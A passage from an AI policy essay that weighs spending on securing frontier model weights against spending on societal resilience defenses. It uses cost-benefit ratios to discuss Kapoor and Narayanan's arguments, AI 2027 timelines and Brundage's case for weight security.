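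Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that rival states can match frontier models within months, so restricting access helps for a few months at most. They think governments should spend their money on screening orders for synthetic biology and finding security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids. Toner reaches a similar conclusion from the falling cost of reproducing any given ability.

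This view corresponds to the formula's case with more harm through other routes, where societal defenses lead by 4.5 to 1.8. It holds only if B is large compared with T and societal programs work at a reasonable cost.

The evidence for a large B is fairly good for hacking, since open-weight models lag by only months. The second input is more doubtful. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government isn't known for doing this well. A defense can be neglected because it is hard to carry out, as well as because people have overlooked it.

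If societal defenses achieved only half their planned effect, cutting all harm by 15%, their ratio in this case would still be 2.3, compared with 1.8 for security. They would fall behind security only if they cut harm by less than 12%. In the base case, a 15% cut would give them a ratio of 1.5, compared with 3.6 for security.

Their view also depends on the lost lead being fairly small, or on security failing against states. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* shows why people disagree about this. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it in November 2025 with three AI 2027 authors, who expected AI progress to speed up dramatically once AI automated AI research. Both groups agreed that the world would not be "normal" if AI that could do virtually everything people do arrived within a decade. The three AI 2027 authors' median dates for such AI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.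 Kapoor and Narayanan expected such systems to need a lot of real-world feedback, which would limit the pace.

A $400 billion loss from a lost lead could represent a 10% chance of losing an advantage worth $4 trillion. Someone who thinks the chance is only 1% would put the expected loss at $40 billion. Security would then still come out ahead, by 2.4 to 1.8, if other routes caused only $20 billion of harm. If they caused $60 billion, societal defenses would come out ahead by 4.2 to 2.4. In this example, doubts about superintelligence are therefore not enough to put societal defenses first, because the harm through other routes also has to be large.

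Kapoor and Narayanan would object to this kind of calculation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that describes the asteroid, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to derive them from. It can even be unclear whether a policy helps or harms, and they doubt that anyone can measure the harm of restricting people's freedom. They recommend policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them are wrong.

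This is a good reason to distrust the difference between 3.6 and 3, but a weaker reason to avoid numbers altogether, since choosing a budget without them still means judging the same quantities. Murray and colleagues also note that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

Security and societal defenses also both do reasonably well by the essay's standard. Across the four cases, the ratio is at least 1.6 for security and at least 1.8 for societal defenses. Hospitals benefit from better security even if no one steals a model, and stopping criminals from stealing weights is useful even if states can still steal them.

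The objection about freedom applies mainly to licensing rules and bans on open-weight models. A company that secures its own weights restricts its staff but doesn't stop anyone else from building or publishing a model. The essay lists the theft of a proprietary model's weights among the shocks that resilience should prepare for. Someone could therefore accept Brundage's case for protecting a few models and still agree with Kapoor and colleagues that resilience is neglected and must become central.
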